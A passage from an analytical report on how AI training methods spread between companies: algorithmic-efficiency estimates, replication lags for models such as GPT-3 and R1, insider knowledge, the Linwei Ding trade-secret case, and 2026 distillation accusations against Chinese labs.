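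The studies partly measure different things. Scher distinguishes catch-up, the fall in the computing power needed to match a capability that somebody already has, from frontier progress, the extent to which better methods help the leader go further. Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the outputs of the leader's model. Scher therefore keeps such distilled models in his data, whereas the main method of *A Rosetta Stone* excludes them. He also includes gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the 2024 paper leaves out. Catch-up is the relevant rate for the spread of dangerous capabilities, and it already includes whatever followers learn from leaders.

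The methods differ as well. The main one in *A Rosetta Stone* resembles the MIT regression. It treats a model's ability as a multiple of the logarithm of its compute, plus a term for the quality of its training techniques. To estimate the multiple, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the same family, which should have been trained with much the same techniques. They had only 12 suitable models, all from three generations of Llama, and any error in the multiple affects every rate they calculate.

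Scher uses a simpler method, drawing a line through the models that each reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score. Across a range of scores, the falls run from about 2× to 30,000× a year. The highest figure comes from a line that starts with Grok 3, which took far more compute than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week later at a similar level. Scher acknowledges that this gap does not reflect a tenfold advance by the field in one week.

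A commenter objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Two other objections stand. Newer models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to use, where this method does not count it. Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The commenter expected the compute needed for a given score to fall by about 13× over the next year, so the two disagreed more about the method than about the numbers.

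Secrecy causes another problem for these estimates. Ho's 2024 model assumed that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. This is false if some keep valuable techniques to themselves, and Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be up to nine times slower than the paper reported. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". His best guess is now 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Amodei, who can see at least one company's unpublished methods, guessed about 4× in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

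Most of these estimates rest on models from 2025 or earlier, and AI systems that do research might have sped up progress since then. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for signs of this in public records, such as those from nanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By August 2026 the records showed no clear acceleration, even though AI systems had contributed to some of them. Progress inside companies could differ.

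Ho doubts that new algorithms alone can explain such rates. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, efficiency would have risen about a million-fold in that time, yet the two designs are not very different. He thinks much of the gain came from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. They pay a great deal for this data, and Surge AI, one supplier, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. If he is right, the most valuable know-how is mainly in data recipes, which take longer to describe than a formula and are of limited use without the data.

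### Techniques that pay off only at scale

The other part of Ho's explanation is that a compute factor can change with the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Over that range, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. The choice of optimizer, by contrast, seemed to make the same difference at every size.

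Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency by 2023, and they attribute close to 90% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to techniques whose value grows with compute. According to Ho's review, most of this came from switching to the transformer and from a better balance between network size and the amount of training data. In their *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the researchers add that most of the other techniques they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold.

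These results suggest that a small actor gains much less from the field's best ideas than a large one. They also weaken the case for secrecy, because both big changes have been public for years. A developer could become more efficient than an LSTM user by buying more chips, without learning anything new. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the pattern as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will fail without limits on compute.

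The totals are uncertain for two reasons. First, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the totals depend on extrapolating the curves to 10²³ FLOP, a hundred thousand times more computing power. Second, Gundlach and colleagues could test only techniques they knew about. Their experiments would miss a secret method that works only in very large runs, which is the kind the leading companies are best placed to find.

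A technique may be useful only in large training runs and still be discovered without one. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used for the experiments in each one's original paper. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, roughly 1/25,000 of the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3. Nine of the 36 took almost no operations, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run. Some of these nine still require a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides the training of one model among many chips, needed a cluster about as fast as 50 Nvidia H100 chips.

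A researcher could have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. A shortage of chips therefore may not stop others from rediscovering a secret. But the compute used to develop a new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that took almost no operations. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which would put much of this research out of reach of small groups.

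Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale and everything the closed companies developed in private. These omissions matter because an idea that works in a small model often fails in a large one. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post published by Epoch AI, reports that the largest advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. The transformer was invented with only eight chips, but finding out how much better it gets in runs millions of times larger took far more compute. A leader that has run such tests knows which ideas are worth the money. If that knowledge leaks, a follower can skip the failures, even if it could have thought of every idea itself.

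### Can better methods close a tenfold gap?

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger had about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho doubts that better methods can make up for a shortage of compute, mainly because a method closes the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. For example, if the richer developer starts ten times ahead and both become five times as efficient, it is still ten times ahead.

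He considers three ways for the poorer developer to catch up. The first is to discover new methods faster. A shortage of chips encourages efficiency, and a company with small training runs can take risks that would be too expensive in large ones. But the richer companies can run more experiments, gain more from techniques that improve with scale, and pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

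A follower could instead copy the leader's methods, but the leader can also copy the follower's, more easily if the follower publishes them. Even a follower that learned everything about a model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the leader moved on. Ho also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply copy the results.

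The third way is distillation. Ho thinks this does favour the follower and could cut the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. He stresses that his evidence is limited.

One could object that Ho compares each route with the whole gap, although their effects multiply. If distillation gave a follower a threefold relative advantage, copying a twofold one and thrift a 1.7-fold one, together they would close the tenfold gap. These numbers are only an illustration. The objection fails only if the last two are close to 1, as Ho's view implies, but his evidence for that is mostly indirect.

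R1 is a better objection because it is a real case. DeepSeek came close to o1 on some benchmarks within months, and if Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1 is right, DeepSeek used a tenth of the compute. Both models depend on an unusually valuable technique. Ho's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained roughly tenfold in efficiency on hard science and mathematics questions, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares the improvement on some benchmarks to that from the transformer. A company without this technique would have needed about ten times the compute to get the same scores, so a single secret can be worth as much as the whole gap.

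Ho accepts that breakthroughs of this size could upset his conclusion. R1 shows that a company with less compute can reach a particular level of capability soon after the leader, but not that it can keep up for long, because OpenAI had the technique first and could go on to use it with far more chips. An improvement can help the company catch up to a given level even if it helps the leader equally. A method that makes everyone five times as efficient leaves the gap at tenfold, but the company with less compute now needs only a fifth as much as before to reach any capability the leader already has.

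## How long training secrets have lasted

Withholding a method that cuts the required compute by 90% protects people only briefly if rivals have it within three months. How long a secret lasts therefore matters as much as the compute it saves. Outsiders can rarely see this directly, because companies seldom disclose when they found a method or when they learned a rival's. They can see the replication lag, which is the time between a capability's first appearance and another actor matching it. A handful of cases since 2019 have good enough dates to compare.

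### GPT-2: a withheld model and a published method

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full model, citing concern about malicious uses (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). The company released the smallest of four versions with a paper on the method, then released the larger ones in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, and wanted time to study the risks.

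Others were working on copies well before November. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his own full-sized version on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By his own account, his copy of OpenAI's smallest model was weaker than the original, so his full-sized version may have been weaker too.

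In August two master's students at Brown University released a copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that the two had no experience with language models. They took the code of Grover, a similar public model, changed its training objective to match GPT-2's and kept nearly all its settings. The training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided the chips.

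The students still had to rebuild the training data. OpenAI had disclosed that it used web pages linked from Reddit but had said very little about how it cleaned them. The students collected the links again, removed Wikipedia, near-copies and text in other languages, and dropped documents shorter than 128 tokens. They could not tell whether these filters resembled OpenAI's, and their attempts to ask the company failed. Their model still predicted text about as well as the original on most test datasets.

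This took six months, and the copy came out three months before OpenAI released its own model. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), the students wanted to show that partial publication is futile. Solaiman and colleagues accept that motivated actors could have reproduced the model from what OpenAI had already described. But the people they saw discussing misuse on public forums understood little about machine learning. These people could perhaps have run a finished model but not trained one, so withholding the model may have delayed them. The team found little evidence of planned misuse but noted that it could not observe states or skilled criminal groups.

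### GPT-3: 23 months with most of the recipe in print

OpenAI published GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies Ben Cottier carried out in 2022, traces how similar models spread. The AI company DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication. The first successful attempt to deliberately copy GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. It performed roughly as well, scoring about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks, but researchers had to apply for the weights.

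Secrecy about methods explains little of the 23 months. In every case that Cottier studied, the developers published the network's design, its settings and details of the training process. He names access to compute as the main obstacle, followed by a shortage of people who could train such models. He estimates that the compute for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Part of the drop in cost came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B covers only about 11 weeks, which suggests that most of the 23 months passed before its engineers started work.

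Money and know-how could partly substitute for each other. Cottier estimates that with a total compute budget of $2 million, only the top three to seven AI developers had the people and hardware to copy GPT-3. With $10 million, about four people with two years of combined experience could have done it, because they could afford failed runs and inefficient training.

EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to copy GPT-3 but got no further than a model with 20 billion parameters. From its experience and Meta's, Cottier estimates what each published or missing piece was worth:

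| Piece | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Published settings | saved EleutherAI 1 month | 0–3 months |
| Unpublished training code | cost EleutherAI 2 months | 1–6 months |
| Unpublished training code | cost Meta 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| Missing datasets and data-processing code | cost EleutherAI 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |

He also estimates that publishing all the settings of such a model saves a follower about 8% (interval 1% to 20%) of the total compute needed to copy it. Missing a piece of explicit knowledge delayed Meta less than EleutherAI, probably because Meta had more resources and more experienced people, whose tacit knowledge could replace it.

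These are one researcher's guesses. Cottier warns that he generalises from a few cases in one narrow field and that many of his conclusions rest on intuition. But even at the top of his interval, the missing code delayed Meta by only six weeks out of 23 months.

### Delayed papers and a law that several companies knew

Developers have also held back finished papers. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, counting from when each paper could have been ready. Both companies seem to have done this partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. He thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models, but did not estimate by how much.

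A more valuable secret from the same period concerned scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's performance improves with its size and training data. OpenAI had published one set in 2020. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Cottier estimates that correcting the balance gives the same performance with about a third of the compute.

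In their post for Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it. They give no source and don't say how long before. If they are right, at least three companies had the same threefold saving while everyone else trained without it. None of the three could have kept it secret alone, and it became public because DeepMind chose to publish it.

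### AlphaFold 2: reconstruction from an outline

AlphaFold 2 is a better test of secrecy, because DeepMind at first described its design only in outline. The program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and DeepMind demonstrated it in a prediction contest in late 2020. DeepMind disclosed that the network used an attention mechanism to compare related protein sequences, that a separate module then built the shape, and that all the parts were trained together. It left out the exact design, the measures of error used in training, and the training tricks.

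A small academic team still came close to AlphaFold 2 within seven months, Epoch AI reports. Its program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80% on a measure of how well the predicted shape matches the real one, against about 90% for AlphaFold 2. By a rough estimate, it also used about half the training compute. Both results look good for a university group, but a ten-point gap in accuracy may matter a great deal to a biologist.

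DeepMind published its full method on the day RoseTTAFold came out, so nobody can tell how long the academics would have needed to gain the last ten points without help.

### Reasoning models

In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about a discovery connected to a secret project called Q* (retold in *Fortune* by Hetzner, 2023). The project's method remained secret. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Buck and Anders count the ten months between these dates as the time the secret lasted before release. This count is valid only if Q* was the work that led to o1, and it is a minimum, since the project must have started before Reuters heard of it.

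Rivals followed quickly. Anthropic may have had a working version within about two weeks of the announcement, though Epoch AI knows this only by word of mouth. On 20 November DeepSeek (2024) put R1-Lite-Preview online and claimed that it matched o1-preview on two sets of mathematics problems. Maginative noted that the company had not yet shared detailed benchmark results or described the training. Outsiders could therefore do little more than try the chatbot.

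According to The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China*, OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, whereas DeepSeek let them see all of its model's reasoning. OpenAI's summaries gave rivals much less material to train on, but DeepSeek still presented a similar model two months later.

DeepSeek released the full R1 on 20 January 2025. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to o1's and notes that DeepSeek shared more about the training than developers usually do. So 14 months after the Reuters report and four months after o1-preview, anyone could read how to train a reasoning model, at least in outline.

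DeepSeek probably did not work out everything in those four months. It had published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm behind R1, in early 2024, before o1-preview existed. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about its method. A company that does not know who else has a technique will struggle to judge what it reveals by releasing a product.

### Copies of R1 within 100 days

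DeepSeek also kept R1's training data and many settings secret, though it released the weights, named its algorithm and described its reward rules. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to fill in what DeepSeek withheld. Some groups worked on the reinforcement learning, as ByteDance did with DAPO. Others tried to match the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

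The best of the second group succeeded. DeepSeek's small 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Two projects that started from models of the same size and family scored slightly higher, Light-R1 with 73.0 and AM with 72.7.

The Light-R1 team collected a million mathematics problems and kept those that a small model usually failed. It then had R1 solve about 76,000 of them and trained on the correct solutions. For a second round, it used about 3,000 problems that were difficult even for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model. Another project, LIMO, reached 57.1 with only 817 carefully chosen examples.

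R1 had written most of the solutions these teams trained on, so they matched a result without finding out how DeepSeek had produced it. R1 itself scored 79.8, and the projects did not show that they could have built a model like it without R1's output. Some of the published scores may also be too high. Zhang and colleagues found that only Light-R1 and LIMO reported proper checks for test questions in their training data, and that several of the public datasets contained questions from one popular test.

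### The cases side by side

| What the developer withheld | First shown | Matched by | Lag | What held the follower back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: largest model, data | Feb 2019 | Brown students, Aug 2019 | 6 months | compute, rebuilding the data |
| GPT-3: model, code, data | May 2020 | Gopher, Dec 2020 | 7 months | doubt that scale was worth the money |
| GPT-3: model, code, data | May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | compute, then expertise |
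| AlphaFold 2: details of the method | late 2020 | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 (nearly) | 7 months | missing design details |
| o1-preview: training method | Sept 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, Nov 2024 (by DeepSeek's account, in mathematics) | 2 months | working out the method |
| o1-preview: training method | Sept 2024 | R1, Jan 2025 | 4 months | working out the method |
| R1: data and settings | Jan 2025 | Light-R1 and others, by about April 2025 (smaller versions only) | about 3 months | missing data and settings |

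The entries for what held back the followers of o1 are inferences, since DeepSeek has not given a history of the project.

Meta had the longest lag even though it could read most of GPT-3's recipe, while DeepSeek had one of the shortest despite OpenAI disclosing almost nothing. In these few cases, the follower's chips, skill and prior work mattered more than how much the leader disclosed.

The selection of cases also makes secrets look short-lived. A technique can enter such a table only after somebody has matched or published it, so the table leaves out anything a company discovered in 2023 and has kept secret since. Others also put more effort into matching famous results than into matching less visible techniques, such as a better way of filtering web pages, so the less visible ones might stay secret much longer.

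### How a demonstration helps followers

For ten months after the first reports of Q*, no rival released a comparable reasoning model. After OpenAI released its own, several did within months. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one developer shows that something can be done, others put much more effort into it.

A working product can bring rivals into a field before anyone has explained how it was made, because it makes success look more likely. Suppose a project costs $20 million and would be worth $100 million if it worked. A company that gives it a 10% chance expects a return of $10 million and doesn't pursue it. When a rival releases a working product, the company may raise its estimate to 80%. The expected return is now $80 million, so the company goes ahead.

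GPT-3 seems to have had this effect. Cottier thinks Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips for such a model, but had not realized how useful these models were or how predictable the gains from larger training runs were. He ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the most important accelerating factor, ahead of donated compute and public software. He guesses that without the papers on GPT-3 and its scaling laws, another developer would have needed about six more months to discover either, with an interval from 1 to 18 months.

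The reasoning models are weaker evidence than they look. DeepSeek had its algorithm before o1-preview came out, and the reports about Q* may themselves have encouraged rivals. Some of those rivals might have released a reasoning model in early 2025 anyway. With AlphaFold 2, the academics had both an outline of the design and proof that it worked, so nobody can tell how much each one helped.

If demonstrations do help this much, a company that keeps a method secret but sells the resulting model still reveals something valuable. To avoid this, it would have to withhold the model too, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for about seven months after completing pretraining. Buck and Anders think that competition has since made such long waits impractical for most companies. Even if a company withholds the model, rivals can learn what is possible from published scores alone, such as those Anthropic released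 for Mythos.

Knowledge of which training methods failed could be among the longest-lasting secrets that AI companies have, because demonstrations and products don't reveal it. For example, Buck believes that OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not by itself produce massive gains in ability. However, there are no dates to show how long such knowledge stayed secret.

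### Why a lag between models is not a lag in knowledge

The lags in the table are the times between models. Measuring how long knowledge took to spread would require the dates when each team came to understand a technique, and hardly any of those are public. Even the dates of models can mislead, because labs may delay publication. Gopher was ready seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but DeepMind did not publish it until December 2021, 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had also delayed its own paper by about four months, so the two models were finished at least 11 months apart.

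When developers are short of compute, they take longer to reproduce a model than to learn how it was made. OPT-175B is the clearest case, since Meta could read about the method long before it trained its own version. Distillation has the opposite effect, because a follower can match a model's scores without understanding how its developer achieved them, as the Light-R1 team did.

Release decisions also matter, especially for comparisons between open-weight and closed models. Alibaba releases most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. Baidu switched from closed to open releases, citing DeepSeek as one of its reasons. Such decisions can shift the open-weight lag overnight without any change in engineers' know-how.

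In April 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had stayed roughly the same distance behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, even as their disadvantage in training compute grew. Chinese companies, which develop many of the open-weight models, had not fallen far behind either. But Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, said the gap with the United States might be widening.

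The followers' lag stayed constant despite their growing shortage of compute, which suggests that something else was helping them. They may have been learning the leaders' methods, finding good methods of their own or relying more on distillation, and the lag alone cannot show which. If they were learning the leaders' methods, the leading companies were failing to keep those methods secret. But companies may guard their methods well and still lose much of the benefit if distillation closes the gap.

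### An insider's 2.5 months

In a Redwood Research post, Buck compares taking a job at a leading AI company, where he could see its private information, with staying outside and owning a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know some months from now. He guesses that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead.

He reached the figure by judgement, after considering what insiders know about safety work, algorithms and the abilities of unreleased models. It is close to the median answer of the company employees he asked, but he did not run a proper survey and says he would like somebody to do one.

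The estimate has serious weaknesses as a measure of how long training secrets last. Buck counts only what helps make AI safe, so he ranks algorithms and network designs as historically the least important kind of inside knowledge. The few secrets he considers relevant to safety include the Chinchilla result and the method behind o1, and the o1 method stayed private for at least ten months.

Buck also has unusual access to information. He talks to researchers at the leading companies all the time, and some have told him things that seemed to be leaks of important proprietary information. Someone without these contacts would gain more from working at one of the companies. But an employee sees only some of one company's secrets. Buck thinks a technical employee learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and an outside researcher doesn't.

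The figure is also an average over many kinds of information, much of which becomes public within weeks when a company releases its next model, so a few techniques could still stay secret for a year or more. Buck and Anders expect the insider's advantage to shrink in the near term, as competition forces companies to release models sooner. They expect it to grow if AI systems begin to speed up research greatly. The leading company could then release less, and a two-month delay would cover much more progress than it does now.

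## How know-how leaves a company or is rebuilt outside it

A rival can get a company's methods by reading what it publishes, hiring its staff, stealing its files or training on its model's answers. Increasingly, it can also use AI systems to rebuild whatever is still missing. Stolen files contain only explicit knowledge, while hired staff also bring tacit knowledge. Training on a model's answers can give a rival the capability itself but hardly any knowledge of how to produce it.

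### Papers and downloadable models

Publication is the fastest channel because everyone gets the material on the same day. It carries only the explicit knowledge that the developer chose to write down.

A developer that releases a model's weights also has to reveal the network's design, because a computer cannot run the weights without an exact description of that design. Anyone who downloads the model can see how many layers and experts it has, how the router chooses among the experts and which tokens are in its vocabulary. If StepFun had released the weights of Step 3.5 Flash without a report, other engineers could still have seen that three layers in four use only the last 512 tokens. But without the test runs that showed how little this reduces performance, they would have had to repeat the tests or trust StepFun's judgement.

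The weights do not come with the training text, the proportions in which it was mixed, the learning rate schedule or the software that ran the cluster. All of these shaped the weights, but nobody knows how to recover the full recipe from them, and at best researchers find clues. Epoch AI describes a method that identifies words and phrases a model uses unusually often and compares these patterns across models. The results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on text generated by OpenAI's models to text generated by Google's Gemini, but Epoch AI is unsure how strong such evidence is.

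A follower often does not need the full training recipe, because it can start from an open-weight model. DAPO and Light-R1 both started from Alibaba's Qwen models and so skipped pretraining. An actor who wants to add one dangerous skill to a capable open-weight model can do the same, and needs know-how only for the later stages of training.

### People who change employers

An engineer who changes employers takes along everything she remembers, including which ideas failed and things nobody wrote down. She can pass on a short explicit secret in one conversation. Tacit knowledge takes longer to transfer, because she has to apply it to a new cluster and new data with new colleagues, but hiring is still the best way to transfer it.

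The laser laboratories that relied on a go-between without practical experience failed. If the same is true of AI, a company gains more by hiring the people who debugged a large training run than by hiring a manager who only read their reports.

Meta's 2025 hiring spree is the most expensive recent test of this channel. If the recruits' knowledge was decisive, they turned it into a much better model, Muse Spark, within about nine months. But Meta also had its own engineers, many chips and everything the field had published since Llama 4, so the recruits' contribution is hard to isolate.

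Epoch AI mentions researchers who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, but notes that others move from followers to leaders, especially academics who leave universities for companies with more chips. It also notes that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, which limits how much American know-how reaches China through returning researchers.

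The same essay cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when companies working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. The estimate covers every way knowledge spreads between companies, including hiring, and market value is a poor measure of technical skill. Epoch AI uses the figure only to argue that the benefits of other companies' research are unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

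### Stolen files: the case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential details of its AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that, according to prosecutors, he began copying files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer. Some press accounts put the total at more than 500 files, others at more than 1,000. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that the jury found he had stolen over 2,000 pages.

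The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, a network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. This is know-how about infrastructure, and the published descriptions of the theft mention no data recipes or training settings. Some of this know-how would be hard to use without Google's chips, though a competent engineer could probably adapt the general design to other chips.

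While Ding was still at Google, a young Chinese technology company offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems for training large models. One of its documents claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding was therefore offering both the explicit knowledge in the files and his own experience with the systems they described. Accounts of the case describe a business plan, not a finished computer, so they don't show how much time the files could have saved.

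In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The judge overturned part of the conviction in August, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He threw out all seven espionage counts, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison on the trade-secret counts, well above the standard range of zero to six months. In October the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing his conviction.

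The case shows that an insider at a large, well-defended company could copy files for many months, and that the law responds slowly. The insider was sentenced more than three years after the last upload, by which time many of the technical details must have been out of date.

Court cases are a poor measure of how common theft is, because prosecutors can charge only the thieves they know about. Outsiders also try to steal from AI companies. Google's threat intelligence group warned in September 2026 that hackers were increasingly targeting companies' AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Source code would give a thief explicit knowledge of the methods.

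### How distillation works

Distillation lets a follower learn from answers the leader sells, without leaked information or staff hired from the leader. The follower sends questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the answers. In the original form of the technique, the student learns the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Customers who only buy a model's answers usually see just the tokens it chose, which are less informative but still useful.

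Distillation takes little text compared with pretraining. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion in total. StepFun pretrained its model on more than four thousand times as much.

The teacher model can also grade answers and create training tasks, so distillation can replace part of a data recipe as well as supply answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek had the company's model Claude score answers for reinforcement learning. It adds that such campaigns can generate tens of thousands of new tasks for a student model to practise on.

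But the follower doesn't learn how the leader trained the teacher model. It doesn't get the pretraining settings or the fixes for unstable runs, and its engineers gain no practice in finding the next fault. When the leader releases a better model, the follower has to collect new answers from it.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China:

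| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding in many steps, use of tools |

These counts are hard to interpret without an estimate of how long each exchange was. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange and at least 10 million exchanges for MiniMax, which gives about 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. At the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to only 1.5 billion tokens. That might be enough to improve a few skills, but it seems unlikely to be the main source of DeepSeek's abilities.

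The channel is fast. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model.

Other American companies reported the same problem that month. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, and Google described similar attempts against Gemini, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

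Anthropic's later figures were much higher. In June it told senators that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September it attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, and over 12 million to DeepSeek within 14 days in July (Exame, 2026, *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*). The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together.

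Some of the more than 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot may have served customers rather than provided training data. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* repeats Anthropic's claim that Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as its own model's work.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused labs and wants tighter limits on chip exports to China, and outsiders cannot check them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the rivals' improvement "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but could not put a precise figure on it.

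DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published the story. Moonshot has told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to the network's design, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Many commentators had little sympathy for Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that the company had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. An American company, Thinking Machines, has reportedly used distillation too, generating early training data with models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

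### Governments take up the dispute

American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July 2026. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened the companies with sanctions and with the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that face American export restrictions.

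The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official on 8 September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), and calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the charge as an attack on China's development. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any of the companies on the Entity List over distillation.

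The advisory is wrong as written on at least one point. It lists GPT-5 among the models whose outputs DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. Later versions of R1 and V3 may explain part of the list.

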